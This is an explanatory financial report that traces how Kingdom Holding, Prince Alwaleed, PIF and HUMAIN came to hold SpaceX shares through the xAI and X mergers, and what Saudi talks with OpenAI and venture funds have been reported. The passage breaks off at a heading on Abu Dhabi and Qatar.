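# Saudi investors in US frontier AI developers: Kingdom Holding, HUMAIN and the Public Investment Fund

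## The Saudi investors, and how Twitter and xAI became part of SpaceX

Saudi investors own part of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, through shares in SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that bought xAI in February 2026. xAI makes the Grok models and is a frontier developer, meaning it trains AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. No Saudi investor has a confirmed direct stake in its American rivals OpenAI or Anthropic.

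The evidence that Anthropic has no Saudi investors dates from mid-2026 and is decent but incomplete. Fortune (2026) listed the company's backers in June, and the sovereign wealth funds among them (funds that invest a state's money) came from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that helped lead Anthropic's May funding round, published an announcement that names no Saudi investor among the round's lead and "significant" investors. Neither list covers every owner, so both could miss a small holding or one held through another fund. Press reports linking Saudi money to OpenAI describe talks rather than a stake.

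### The four investors

Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a member of the Saudi royal family, invests in his own name and through Kingdom Holding, a Riyadh-listed investment company that he chairs and controls. The company's investments extend beyond technology. More than 40% of them are inside Saudi Arabia, according to MEED (2026), a Middle East business publication, including the Jeddah development where a tower over a kilometre high is under construction. In June 2026 Kingdom Holding held 42.4 million SpaceX shares, about a third of one percent of the total, according to *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (Arab News, 2026).

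The other two investors are state-owned. The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Its SpaceX shares were worth $23.25 billion on 30 September 2026, according to Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026). HUMAIN, founded in 2025, is an AI company owned by PIF. Hancock (2026) reported in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* that HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it, and that HUMAIN's xAI holding then converted into SpaceX shares.

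Kingdom Holding has both private and state investors. PIF bought about 17% of the company in 2022. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Kingdom Holding Buys $400 Million Stake in xAI* still put PIF's stake at 17% when it reported Kingdom Holding's purchase in xAI's December 2024 funding round. Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرباح "المملكة القابضة" السعودية تهوي 62% في الربع الثالث* (November 2026) still described Kingdom Holding as owned by the prince and PIF, but gave no percentages.

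Kingdom Holding's stake in SpaceX is therefore partly state-owned, through PIF. If PIF still owns 17% of Kingdom Holding, its portion of the stake is about 7.2 million shares, or roughly 0.05% of SpaceX. That is small compared with what PIF holds directly. According to Kingdom Holding, the prince and the company first invested in Twitter in 2011, eleven years before PIF bought into Kingdom Holding.

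### Funding rounds, valuations and dilution

For most of this history the companies were private, so their shares had no stock market price. Private companies raise money by selling new shares in funding rounds, which are usually lettered in order (Series A, Series B and so on). A company's valuation is the price per share in its latest round multiplied by its total number of shares.

When a company sells new shares in a funding round, existing investors own a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution, but their stakes can still rise in value. Suppose an investor owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and the last buyer paid $2 million a share. The company is valued at $200 million, and the investor's 10% stake is worth $20 million on paper. The company then raises $100 million by selling 25 new shares to other people at $4 million each. It now has 125 shares and a valuation of $500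 million. The investor's stake has fallen to 8%, but its value has doubled to $40 million because the new buyers paid twice the old price.

xAI went through this quickly. Kingdom Holding's stock exchange filing, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported it, put the company at $25 billion in its Series B round and $45 billion in Series C, both in 2024. By November 2025 the figure was $230 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI joins SpaceX in historic merger driven by AI ambitions* (2026). An early investor who bought nothing more would have ended with a smaller percentage of a far more expensive company.

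In a merger paid for in shares, the two valuations matter only because their ratio determines how much of the combined company each side's owners get. Doubling both valuations would leave every owner with the same percentage. Both mergers described below were paid for in shares, and each combined companies that Musk controlled.

### From Twitter to SpaceX in four steps

Musk took Twitter private in October 2022 for $44 billion, or $54.20 a share. Bensinger reported for Reuters, in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, that seven banks lent Musk $13 billion for the purchase. Ordinary shareholders received cash. Prince Alwaleed instead moved almost 35 million Twitter shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the sale price, into the new parent company. He exchanged shares he could sell on any trading day for a minority stake in an indebted private company. Musk later renamed Twitter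 X.

In the second step, xAI bought X on 28 March 2025. Musk announced in a post on X that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). The merged company was named XAI Holdings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025). By Musk's numbers, X's owners received about 29% of the new company and xAI's owners about 71%.

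Whether $33 billion was a fair price for X mattered to anyone who held shares in only one of the two companies. Kingdom Holding was partly insulated because it held shares in both, and any value that X's owners lost through a low price went to xAI's owners. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that the $45 billion headline figure was no coincidence, because it was exactly $1 billion more than Musk had paid in 2022. An xAI investor who would not be named told Bensinger that Musk had not asked investors for their approval.

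SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. One unnamed person told Reuters that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and another that the combined company's shares would be priced at about $527. Those valuations gave xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company. They would have received about 22% at the most recent earlier valuations, which were $800 billion for SpaceX in an insider share sale and $230 billion for xAI.

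SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, treats both mergers as deals between entities "under common control". Because of this accounting category, SpaceX's published results for earlier years now include xAI and X as though the companies had always been together. The term also fits the fact that Musk was on both sides of each deal. The valuations of $80 billion, $33 billion and $250 billion are therefore weaker evidence of worth than a price negotiated with an outside buyer.

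The last step was the listing. SpaceX first split its shares five for one, effective 4 May 2026. The split left each owner's percentage stake unchanged but cut the value of one share from $526.59 to about $105.32, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Holders Sign Off on 5-for-1 Stock Split Ahead of IPO* (2026). Share prices from before and after the split therefore can't be compared directly. SpaceX then sold 555,555,555 new shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion. Trading began on 12 June, as scheduled in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The banks that handled the sale also had an option to buy another 83 million shares. When the offering closed, SpaceX announced that they had used the whole option, which raised the total to about $86 billion.

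The table follows an existing owner through the four steps. The figures in its last column are calculated from the valuations and share counts, not taken from filings.

| Step | Held before | Held after | What a 1% owner ended up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk buys Twitter, October 2022 | Shares in listed Twitter | Cash, or shares in the private parent | $440 million in cash, or shares in the parent |
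| xAI buys X, 28 March 2025 | Shares in X or in xAI | Shares in XAI Holdings | From X: 0.29%. From xAI: 0.71% |
| SpaceX buys xAI, 2 February 2026 | Shares in XAI Holdings or in SpaceX | Shares in SpaceX | From xAI: 0.20%. From SpaceX: 0.80% |
| SpaceX lists, 12 June 2026 | Private SpaceX shares | The same shares, now with a market price | 0.95% |

An investor who owned 1% of X in early 2025 and never bought or sold would have held a stake worth $330 million at Musk's price. After the two mergers, that stake would have become at most 6.9 million SpaceX shares, counted after the split. Those shares were worth about $940 million at the listing price but made up only about 0.05% of SpaceX. The share count is a maximum because xAI sold more shares between the two mergers, including those in HUMAIN's round, and each sale diluted the earlier owners further.

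An owner's percentage of SpaceX also depends on which shares are counted. The total after the listing, about 13.2 billion shares, includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can already vote but will keep only if SpaceX reaches certain goals, including a city of a million people on Mars. Excluding them raises every other owner's percentage by about a tenth. Voting power differs from ownership because most of Musk's shares carry ten votes each. His shares gave him about 82% of the votes at the listing.

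### How much of a SpaceX share is AI

Whoever owns 1% of SpaceX has an indirect 1% interest in xAI, as well as in the rockets and the Starlink satellite internet service. SpaceX does not offer these separately. Any figure for how much of the share price buyers are paying for AI can only be an estimate.

SpaceX reports three segments: Space, Connectivity (mostly Starlink) and AI, which includes Grok, the X platform and the data centres. Under the February merger terms, xAI made up 20% of the combined company's value. The AI segment's share of revenue is higher. In April to June 2026 it took in $2.56 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), or 33% of the company total of $7.81 billion reported in Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Its share of capital spending is higher still, at 61% in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. Profit can't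 be used to measure the segment's share, because AI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, while Connectivity earned $4.4 billion.

Much of what SpaceX books as AI revenue has nothing to do with Grok. Of the $2.56 billion, $1.6 billion came from renting computing capacity to other companies under cloud services agreements. The remainder, a little under $1 billion, came from Grok and the X platform together and made up about 12% of SpaceX's revenue. The cloud customer SpaceX names is Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of about 325,000 Nvidia processors, though either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Saudi shareholders in SpaceX therefore benefit from Anthropic's payments without owning any of Anthropic.

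None of these measures is the right one. Investors pay for what they expect a business to earn later, and this quarter's sales are a poor guide to that. The merger's 20% at least comes from valuing xAI by itself, although whoever set that value was on both sides of the deal. A fifth to a third seems a defensible working range. That would make about $4.7 billion to $7.7 billion of PIF's $23.25 billion holding an investment in AI, and the rest an investment in satellites and launches.

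SpaceX agreed in the second quarter of 2026 to buy Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, for $60 billion, and in August it expected to complete the purchase by the end of September. It planned to pay in new shares, about 444 million at the listing price, which would reduce every existing owner's percentage stake by roughly 3%. The purchase would also make AI a larger part of SpaceX's business.

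## Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed's stake, from Twitter to SpaceX shares

Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding own separate blocks of SpaceX shares. The prince's shares come mostly from Twitter stock that he kept when Musk bought the company, while Kingdom Holding's come mostly from $800 million in cash that it invested in xAI in 2024. Public statements often add the two holdings together or credit one owner with both, so reported figures for the investment vary widely.

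### Cash paid in and shares carried over

Kingdom Holding (2011) announced on 19 December 2011 that it and Prince Alwaleed had invested $300 million in Twitter, but did not say how much each contributed. They acquired roughly 3% of the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudi prince invests $300 million in Twitter* (2011). *Twitter doesn't really raise money from Saudi prince* (Primack, 2011) reported that the deal was a secondary purchase, meaning that they bought existing shares from earlier owners and none of the money went to Twitter.

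In December 2025, Kingdom Holding gave a lower figure of $130 million for the joint 2011 investment, according to MEED. Al-Eqtisadiah's *من تويتر إلى SpaceX .. رهان المملكة القابضة يتضاعف 7.6 مرة* (2026) counted only the company's own money, which was $50 million in 2011 and another $50 million in 2015.

Later share counts fit the original $300 million better than $130 million. Fortune (2015) reported in October 2015 that the prince had just doubled his investment. A US securities filing showed 30.1 million Twitter shares in his name and 4.85 million in Kingdom Holding's, worth $1 billion in all, or about $29 a share. At that price, the company's second $50 million would have bought about 1.75 million shares, so its first $50 million must have bought about 3.1 million, at roughly $16 each. At $16 a share, $300 million buys about 19 million shares, and twice that is close to the 35 million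 in the filing. A first investment of $130 million would have bought only about 8 million.

The two investors kept these shares, worth $1.89 billion at the sale price, when Musk took over Twitter in 2022. If the split had not changed since 2015, about $1.63 billion of that belonged to the prince and $263 million to Kingdom Holding.

Kingdom Holding put new cash into xAI in 2024. Kingdom Holding (2024) announced in December that buying into xAI's Series C round had brought its "total investment value" to $800 million. The phrase must mean money spent rather than market value, because xAI's valuation had risen 80% since Series B. An earlier $400 million would by then have been worth $720 million, and the total would have passed $1.1 billion. The $800 million is therefore two payments of about $400 million. The finance chief dates the first to July 2024 in Kingdom Holding's *Integrated Annual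 Report 2025*. The same report elsewhere gives the total as $900 million, which matches Al-Eqtisadiah's sum once the $100 million spent on Twitter is included.

| Date | Kingdom Holding's new cash | Shares carried over (prince and company together) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $50 million | None |
| 2015 | $50 million | None |
| October 2022 | None | 34.95 million Twitter shares, worth $1.89 billion |
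| July 2024, Series B | About $400 million | None |
| December 2024, Series C | About $400 million | None |
| March 2025 | None | X and xAI shares become XAI Holdings shares |
| February 2026 | None | XAI Holdings shares become SpaceX shares |

A rough calculation links these sums to the SpaceX stake. If the $31 billion of Twitter's purchase price that banks did not lend was all equity, Kingdom Holding's Twitter shares came to about 0.85% of X. The cash it invested in 2024 bought 1.6% of xAI in Series B and 0.9% in Series C. At the prices Musk set for the X merger, these holdings together would be worth 2% of the merged company, or 1.8% after xAI's later $20 billion funding round. The annual report values the stake at $4.5 billion and xAI at $250 billion, which also gives 1.8%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out some dilution, but it shows that nearly nine-tenths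 of Kingdom Holding's stake came from the 2024 cash and the rest from Twitter.

By contrast, most of what Prince Alwaleed appears to own would have come from his Twitter shares. Those shares would have become about 1.4% of xAI, worth $3.5 billion when SpaceX bought it.

### The "second largest" claim

When xAI bought X in March 2025, the prince posted that his companies were the second-largest investors in both. He also said he had requested the merger and expected the combined holdings to be worth $4 billion to $5 billion, Bensinger reported. That valuation was reasonable. By the method above, the two investors held about 3.5% of a company that Musk had just priced at $113 billion, which made their stake worth about $4 billion.

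The ranking is plausible for X if it counts the prince and Kingdom Holding together, since they kept about 6% of the equity in the 2022 takeover. It is harder to check for xAI, a private company that doesn't have to publish a list of its owners. Kingdom Holding's two purchases gave it at most 2.5% of xAI before the merger.

Kingdom Holding still calls itself "the second-largest shareholder in X" in its annual report for 2025. By then X's only shareholder was its parent company. Most of the Twitter shares behind the ranking had belonged to the prince, and Kingdom Holding itself had held under 1% of X. The ranking does not hold for SpaceX either. Nair (2026), in *SpaceX surge further boosts Saudi billionaire prince's fortune*, put the venture firm Founders Fund at roughly 3% of SpaceX and Sequoia Capital at about 1.5%. The prince and Kingdom Holding together had 0.63%, and PIF's holding is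 also larger than theirs.

The only evidence that Prince Alwaleed asked for the merger is his own account. Musk reportedly sought no approval from investors, but the prince could have asked for the deal without having any say in the decision.

### The SpaceX shares

Arab News reported that Kingdom Holding's June 2026 filing listed 42.4 million Class A shares in SpaceX, which carry one vote each. The filing gave the stake as 0.34% of the company and its carrying value, the amount recorded in Kingdom Holding's accounts, as $4.47 billion on 31 March. That works out to about $105.40 a share, which is the reported merger price of about $527 adjusted for the five-for-one split, so Kingdom Holding was carrying the shares at the merger price in March. Before the split it would have held about 8.5 million shares.

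The 0.34% figure is the stake just before SpaceX sold new shares to the public. SpaceX then had about 12.6 billion shares, including Musk's restricted ones. After the listing it had about 13.2 billion, which makes the stake 0.32%. According to Darasha (2026), Kingdom Holding estimated before the listing that its shares would be worth $5.67 billion if SpaceX reached a value of $1.75 trillion, which also works out to 0.32%.

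Nair also put the prince's "personal exposure" at about 0.29%. This could mean shares he holds separately or his indirect interest through Kingdom Holding, since he owns 78.1% of the company and 78.1% of its 0.34% stake is 0.27%. In May, the company had put its own stake and that of the prince's private office at a combined 0.63%, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed’s combined stake in SpaceX may top $10.6B* (2026). That is the sum of 0.34% and 0.29%, so the prince's shares are separate from Kingdom Holding's.

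The May statement valued Kingdom Holding's and the prince's stakes at a combined $8.32 billion, when SpaceX was worth $1.25 trillion. Subtracting Kingdom Holding's $4.47 billion leaves $3.85 billion for the prince, or about 36.5 million shares. Including his 78.1% of Kingdom Holding's stake, he has an economic interest in nearly 70 million shares, a little over half a percent of SpaceX.

On 5 February 2026, three days after the merger, Kingdom Holding valued the joint investments at $9.2 billion, according to MEED. Its May figure was $880 million lower, at $8.32 billion, even though it used the same $1.25 trillion valuation as the merger. The February figure may have used ownership percentages from before xAI's $20 billion round, since ignoring that round's dilution would raise $8.32 billion to about $9.1 billion. A sale between February and May could also explain the gap, but it would have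 to be the prince's, because the value of Kingdom Holding's own stake barely changed between the end of 2025 and March 2026. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The May figure is the better one to use because it agrees with the filing.

MEED also reports a company claim that the joint holding was worth $7.5 billion, and dates the figure to 2024. That date can't be right if the prince expected $4 billion to $5 billion in March 2025. The figure fits late 2025, when 3.3% of xAI would have been worth $7.6 billion at the company's $230 billion valuation.

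### What the shares are worth

Kingdom Holding had to estimate the value of its stake from funding rounds and merger terms until the listing in June 2026, and has used the market price since then. In the table, the values for 31 March, the first day's close and 30 June come from Kingdom Holding, and the others are 42.4 million shares multiplied by the share price.

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of Kingdom Holding's stake |
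|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $105.40 (merger price, adjusted for the split) | $4.47 billion |
| 12 June, listing price | $135.00 | $5.7 billion |
| 12 June, first day's close | $160.95 | $6.83 billion |
| 30 June | $170.86 | $7.25 billion |
| 4 August | $125.33 | $5.3 billion |
| 5 August | $108.10 | $4.6 billion |

The drop on 5 August followed SpaceX's first results as a listed company. According to Al Jazeera's *SpaceX shares slide on the heels of first quarterly report*, heavy spending had alarmed investors. Kingdom Holding's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release*, published on 6 August, valued the stake at $7.25 billion. That was correct for 30 June but about $2.7 billion more than the stake was worth at the 5 August close of $108.10 a share, by which point almost all of the gain since the merger had gone.

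The August value is now out of date. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026), for example, reported a further 2.2% fall between 10 and 12 November. Each $10 change in the share price changes the value of Kingdom Holding's stake by about $424 million and the prince's by about $365 million.

### What the stake means for Kingdom Holding

Kingdom Holding's market value was about $14.9 billion when trading opened in Riyadh on 14 June, by Nair's figures, and the SpaceX shares equalled nearly half of it. They made up only 27% of the company's gross assets on 30 June, by its estimate. The percentages differ because the stock market values Kingdom Holding well below what the company says its assets are worth. Kingdom Holding's shares closed at 13.50 riyals on 14 June, while the company put its net assets at 24.17 riyals a share two weeks later.

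Kingdom Holding's shares rose as much as 5% that morning but ended the day down 6.4%, even though SpaceX had gained 19% in its first session. Al-Eqtisadiah's *سبيس إكس" يصعد .. و"المملكة القابضة" يهبط 6% تحت ضغط سؤال التسييل* (2026) attributed the fall to investors shifting their attention from the size of the gain to when the company could turn it into cash. Ordinary profit-taking could also explain the fall, since Kingdom Holding's shares had already climbed about 78% since February on hopes of the listing.

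The largest single gain came before the listing. In February 2026 Kingdom Holding told the Saudi exchange that the SpaceX merger would add 11.6 billion riyals (about $3.1 billion) to its net assets, according to Argaam's *KHC says xAI revaluation increases NAV by SAR 11.6B* (2026). The company booked the gain in its 2025 accounts, although the merger took place a month after that year ended. Kingdom Holding's *2025 Earnings Release* (2026) loosely describes the uplift as "more than three times the 2024 carrying value". Subtracting the gain from the stake's year-end value of 16.75 billion riyals gives an old carrying value of about 5.15 billion, so the new total is more than three times the old value and the uplift is a little over twice it.

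Under the accounting category that Kingdom Holding uses, changes in the stake's value go directly to shareholders' equity, not profit. Equity could therefore rise 50% in 2025, to 58.4 billion riyals, while net profit was 2.1 billion. The fall in SpaceX's share price between 30 June and 5 August cut the stake's value by about 10 billion riyals, or 15% of the equity Kingdom Holding had just reported, but would not have reduced its profit. The company can't spend any gains on the stake until it sells shares.

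### The lock-up

Kingdom Holding could not sell its SpaceX shares freely at the listing. Its filing described a lock-up, a period in which existing owners may not sell, of up to 180 days from listing. Some shares could be sold earlier, depending on SpaceX's earnings releases and share price. The 180th day after 12 June is 9 December 2026. *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026) puts the release of the last restricted shares after the market closes on 8 December, which makes the 9th the first full day they can trade.

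There is no public sign that Kingdom Holding has sold any of its SpaceX shares. The company listed 42.4 million shares in its August release and classifies them as a long-term investment. In November Al-Eqtisadiah reported that third-quarter profit had fallen 61.7%, to 304 million riyals, and did not mention a SpaceX sale among the causes. This is weak evidence that no sale took place, because a gain recorded outside profit could have been left out of the report. The year-end accounts should be clearer, because they will show how many shares the company kept after the lock-up ended.

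## The Saudi state's stake in SpaceX, and its reported talks with OpenAI and venture funds

The Saudi state owns SpaceX shares through both HUMAIN and PIF. HUMAIN has published what it paid, but PIF's filings give only the number of shares and their value, so any account of how PIF got its shares relies on press reports and calculations.

### HUMAIN's $3 billion

HUMAIN announced on 18 February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI's $20 billion Series E round. By then, xAI's merger with SpaceX had converted the holding into SpaceX shares. Two other Gulf investors in the round, the Qatar Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's MGX, had been publicly known since January, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

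HUMAIN called itself a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI. If it invested at the $230 billion valuation reported in November 2025, it bought about 1.3% of the company. Kingdom Holding had about 1.8% by then, for less than a third of the money, because it had invested earlier and at much lower valuations.

Bloomberg estimated that HUMAIN's stake became 0.24% of the merged company, EnterpriseAM reported. That equals the $3 billion HUMAIN paid divided by SpaceX's $1.25 trillion merger valuation, so the estimate assumes the stake's value had not changed since the purchase. At the merger price, adjusted for the later split, $3 billion equals about 28.5 million SpaceX shares. The share count could be closer to 31 million, because HUMAIN may have bought at a $230 billion valuation of xAI and the merger valued xAI at $250 billion.

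HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, called the investment "a home run" in an interview for *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (Martin, 2026), but its return depends heavily on the valuation date. At SpaceX's closing price on 5 August, 28.5 million shares were worth $3.1 billion, barely more than HUMAIN had paid. At the 17 November close of $141.70, they were worth about $4 billion, a gain of roughly a third in nine months.

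PIF's stake in HUMAIN fell from 100% to 51% at the start of November, when Aramco, the state oil company, completed its purchase of the other 49% (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). If the SpaceX shares stayed inside HUMAIN, PIF's portion is now about 14.5 million shares and Aramco's about 14 million. The state controls both owners, though Aramco is listed and also has private shareholders.

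### The data centres planned with xAI

HUMAIN and xAI were business partners before HUMAIN became a shareholder. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, they committed to deploy Grok in Saudi Arabia and to develop data centres together that could draw more than 500 megawatts of power. The project would exceed the capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026, which official figures put at 467 megawatts, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026).

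It is unclear whether HUMAIN has begun building any of this capacity for xAI. HUMAIN's February statement still described both the data centres and the Grok deployment as commitments, and the construction news since then concerns HUMAIN's wider programme:

- By September 2026, HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt had started on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
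- In mid-October HUMAIN was still seeking a contractor for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, a job worth an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).
- The first customer for HUMAIN's campus at Neom, the giant development that includes Oxagon, is the cloud computing company Nebius, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).
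- HUMAIN also expanded its deal with the chipmaker Nvidia by 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

The unnamed customer could be xAI, but HUMAIN has deals with several American technology companies. Even if it is xAI, 50 megawatts is no more than a tenth of the capacity that HUMAIN and xAI agreed on.

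HUMAIN also needs money and chips. It wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres and is preparing a stock market listing, which Amin hopes to complete by 2029. An analyst told Hancock that Saudi Arabia does not yet have the US export status that lets G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Amin told Martin that he saw no obstacles to getting the chips, and that demand had held up despite the US-Iran war, in which attacks hit AI infrastructure elsewhere in the Gulf. Amin has reason to sound confident because he is raising billions of dollars, so the sites under construction are better evidence of progress than his statements.

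### PIF's 154 million shares

PIF's own SpaceX holding is more than five times the size of HUMAIN's. It appears in PIF's Form 13F, the quarterly US filing in which large investment managers list their US-traded shares. According to Blarkad's *PUBLIC INVESTMENT FUND* (2026), PIF's filing for 31 March 2026 listed four holdings, worth $12 billion together. SpaceX was not among them because it was private at the time, and these filings do not include private companies.

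PIF's filing for 30 June, the first after SpaceX's listing, included 154,146,835 of the company's Class A shares, worth $26.34 billion. *PIF holds $26.3bn stake in SpaceX as of end of June* (Gad, 2026) described this as a new investment made during the second quarter. The filing can't establish that, because shares PIF had owned for years would also have appeared there for the first time.

The filing for 30 September listed the same number of shares, then worth $23.25 billion. They made up about 1.1% of SpaceX's 13.58 billion shares, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio*. By the close on 17 November, their value had fallen further, to $21.84 billion.

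SpaceX made up 80.2% of PIF's US-listed shares in its September filing, up from 69.5% in June, even though PIF had bought no more SpaceX shares and the stake had lost $3 billion in value. The percentage rose because another large holding, the video game company Electronic Arts, left the list after PIF and two partners took it private. PIF is less dependent on SpaceX than the percentage suggests, because the filing covers only $29 billion of US-listed shares. SpaceX is between 2% and 3% of PIF's total assets of about $900 billion.

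The unchanged share count is also weak evidence of PIF's intentions, because PIF could not have sold its older shares freely by the end of September if they are under a lock-up like Kingdom Holding's. The filing for 31 December, due in February 2027, will be the first to cover a date after the lock-up ends.

### Did PIF buy shares in the listing?

Two unnamed people told Sriram and Wang of Reuters that PIF owned just under 1% of SpaceX in April 2026. The same people said that SpaceX and PIF had discussed an anchor investment of about $5 billion, a large purchase PIF would commit to before the share sale opened to others. The purchase would have offset part of the dilution of PIF's stake from the new shares. No one had made a final decision, and PIF declined to comment.

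In June, the day before trading began, Eye of Riyadh's *PIF bids for shares in SpaceX’s IPO* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that PIF and the Kuwait Investment Authority had each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares. Buyers in a popular listing often get fewer shares than they order. Ehsan notes that how PIF obtained its shares is still unconfirmed.

A rough calculation from PIF's share count is consistent with the Reuters report of a stake just under 1%. At the listing price of $135, $5 billion buys 37 million shares. Subtracting those from PIF's 154.1 million leaves 117.1 million, or 0.93% of the roughly 12.6 billion shares SpaceX had before the listing.

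The numbers are also consistent with PIF having bought nothing. PIF's filing may include HUMAIN's 28.5 million shares, which the Reuters figure may have left out. In that case, PIF's own stake before the listing would have been 125.7 million shares, almost exactly 1%. The table compares these and other possibilities. All its figures are calculations, and the rows that count HUMAIN's shares in the filing assume the Reuters figure excluded them.

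| PIF's purchase in the listing | HUMAIN's shares counted in PIF's filing? | PIF's own shares before the listing | Percentage of SpaceX | Just under 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 154.1 million | 1.22% | No |
| $1 billion | No | 146.7 million | 1.16% | No |
| $5 billion | No | 117.1 million | 0.93% | Yes |
| None | Yes | 125.7 million | 1.00% | Roughly |
| $5 billion | Yes | 88.6 million | 0.70% | No |

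One precedent suggests that the filing leaves out HUMAIN's holdings. PIF's shares in the video game company Take-Two dropped out of its 13F total after it transferred them to its subsidiary Savvy, according to Arab News' *Saudi Public Investment Fund cuts US equity holdings to $12.9bn*. If PIF treats HUMAIN the same way, a purchase of several billion dollars in the listing is the likelier explanation.

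This evidence is weak, though, because a single precedent may not apply to HUMAIN, and the match in the third row depends on counting Musk's restricted shares in the total. Without them, 117.1 million shares would have been 1.04% of SpaceX, slightly more than Reuters reported. A $5 billion purchase is consistent with the reports, but the arithmetic doesn't prove that PIF made one.

The state's total holding also depends on whether the filing includes HUMAIN's shares. If it does, the total is the 154.1 million shares that PIF reported, or 1.1% of SpaceX. If it doesn't, PIF and HUMAIN together have about 183 million shares, or 1.3%.

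### Talks with Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI

The New York Times reported in March 2024, citing three people briefed on the plans, that the Saudi government intended to create an AI fund of about $40 billion. PIF had discussed a partnership with the US venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which might open an office in Riyadh, according to a Reuters summary in Arab News, *Saudi Arabia plans $40bn push into artificial intelligence, NYT reports* (2024). The fund was due to start in the second half of 2024, but no $40 billion fund involving the firm is known to have opened.

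PIF launched HUMAIN in May 2025 instead, and Amin soon announced a $10 billion venture fund for start-ups in the United States, Europe and Asia. He planned to open it that summer, according to Arab News' *PIF's HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025). In September 2026 it still had not opened. Amin told Martin that it would launch before the end of the year and might be larger than first planned. It will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to bring staff to the country. Meanwhile, HUMAIN has taken stakes in some AI start-ups, including Luma AI, which generates video.

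In June 2025, The Information, citing two people familiar with the fundraising, reported that OpenAI had spoken to PIF, the Indian conglomerate Reliance and MGX about the next part of its $40 billion funding round. Each could invest at least hundreds of millions of dollars; $400 million would have been 1% of the round. OpenAI had also discussed raising at least $100 million each from the US firms Coatue and Founders Fund, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI seeks funding from Saudi PIF, India’s Reliance, UAE’s MGX* (2025). There is no confirmation that PIF invested.

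The Saudi government has continued to talk with OpenAI. Its communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, met OpenAI leaders and venture capital firms in Silicon Valley in September 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* (Al-Kinani, 2026). The meetings covered AI infrastructure, applications and investment, but no stake in OpenAI was reported.

The Gulf money in OpenAI's latest fundraising talks appears to come mainly from the UAE. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, reported in October on a planned $30 billion round. 金融界 (2026), in *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资 多家基金或组建财团注资最高100亿美元*, reported that UAE funds might together provide up to $10 billion of it, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The other possible investors it named were all American. In November, Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships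 across energy, government, investment*, referred more loosely to interest from "regional funds", which could include a Saudi investor but is not evidence of one. There are no known Saudi talks with Anthropic, which has turned down Saudi money in the past.

Some Saudi money may have reached OpenAI indirectly. The Information reported that PIF used to back technology start-ups through dozens of US venture funds, including funds at Andreessen Horowitz and Iconiq Capital, and through SoftBank's Vision Fund. SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion round, and Andreessen Horowitz was discussing investing more in OpenAI in October 2026. But a venture firm usually runs many separate funds, and an investor in one has no stake in what the others buy. Estimating PIF's indirect share would require knowing which funds it is in and which of them hold OpenAI.

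### Abu Dhabi and Qatar

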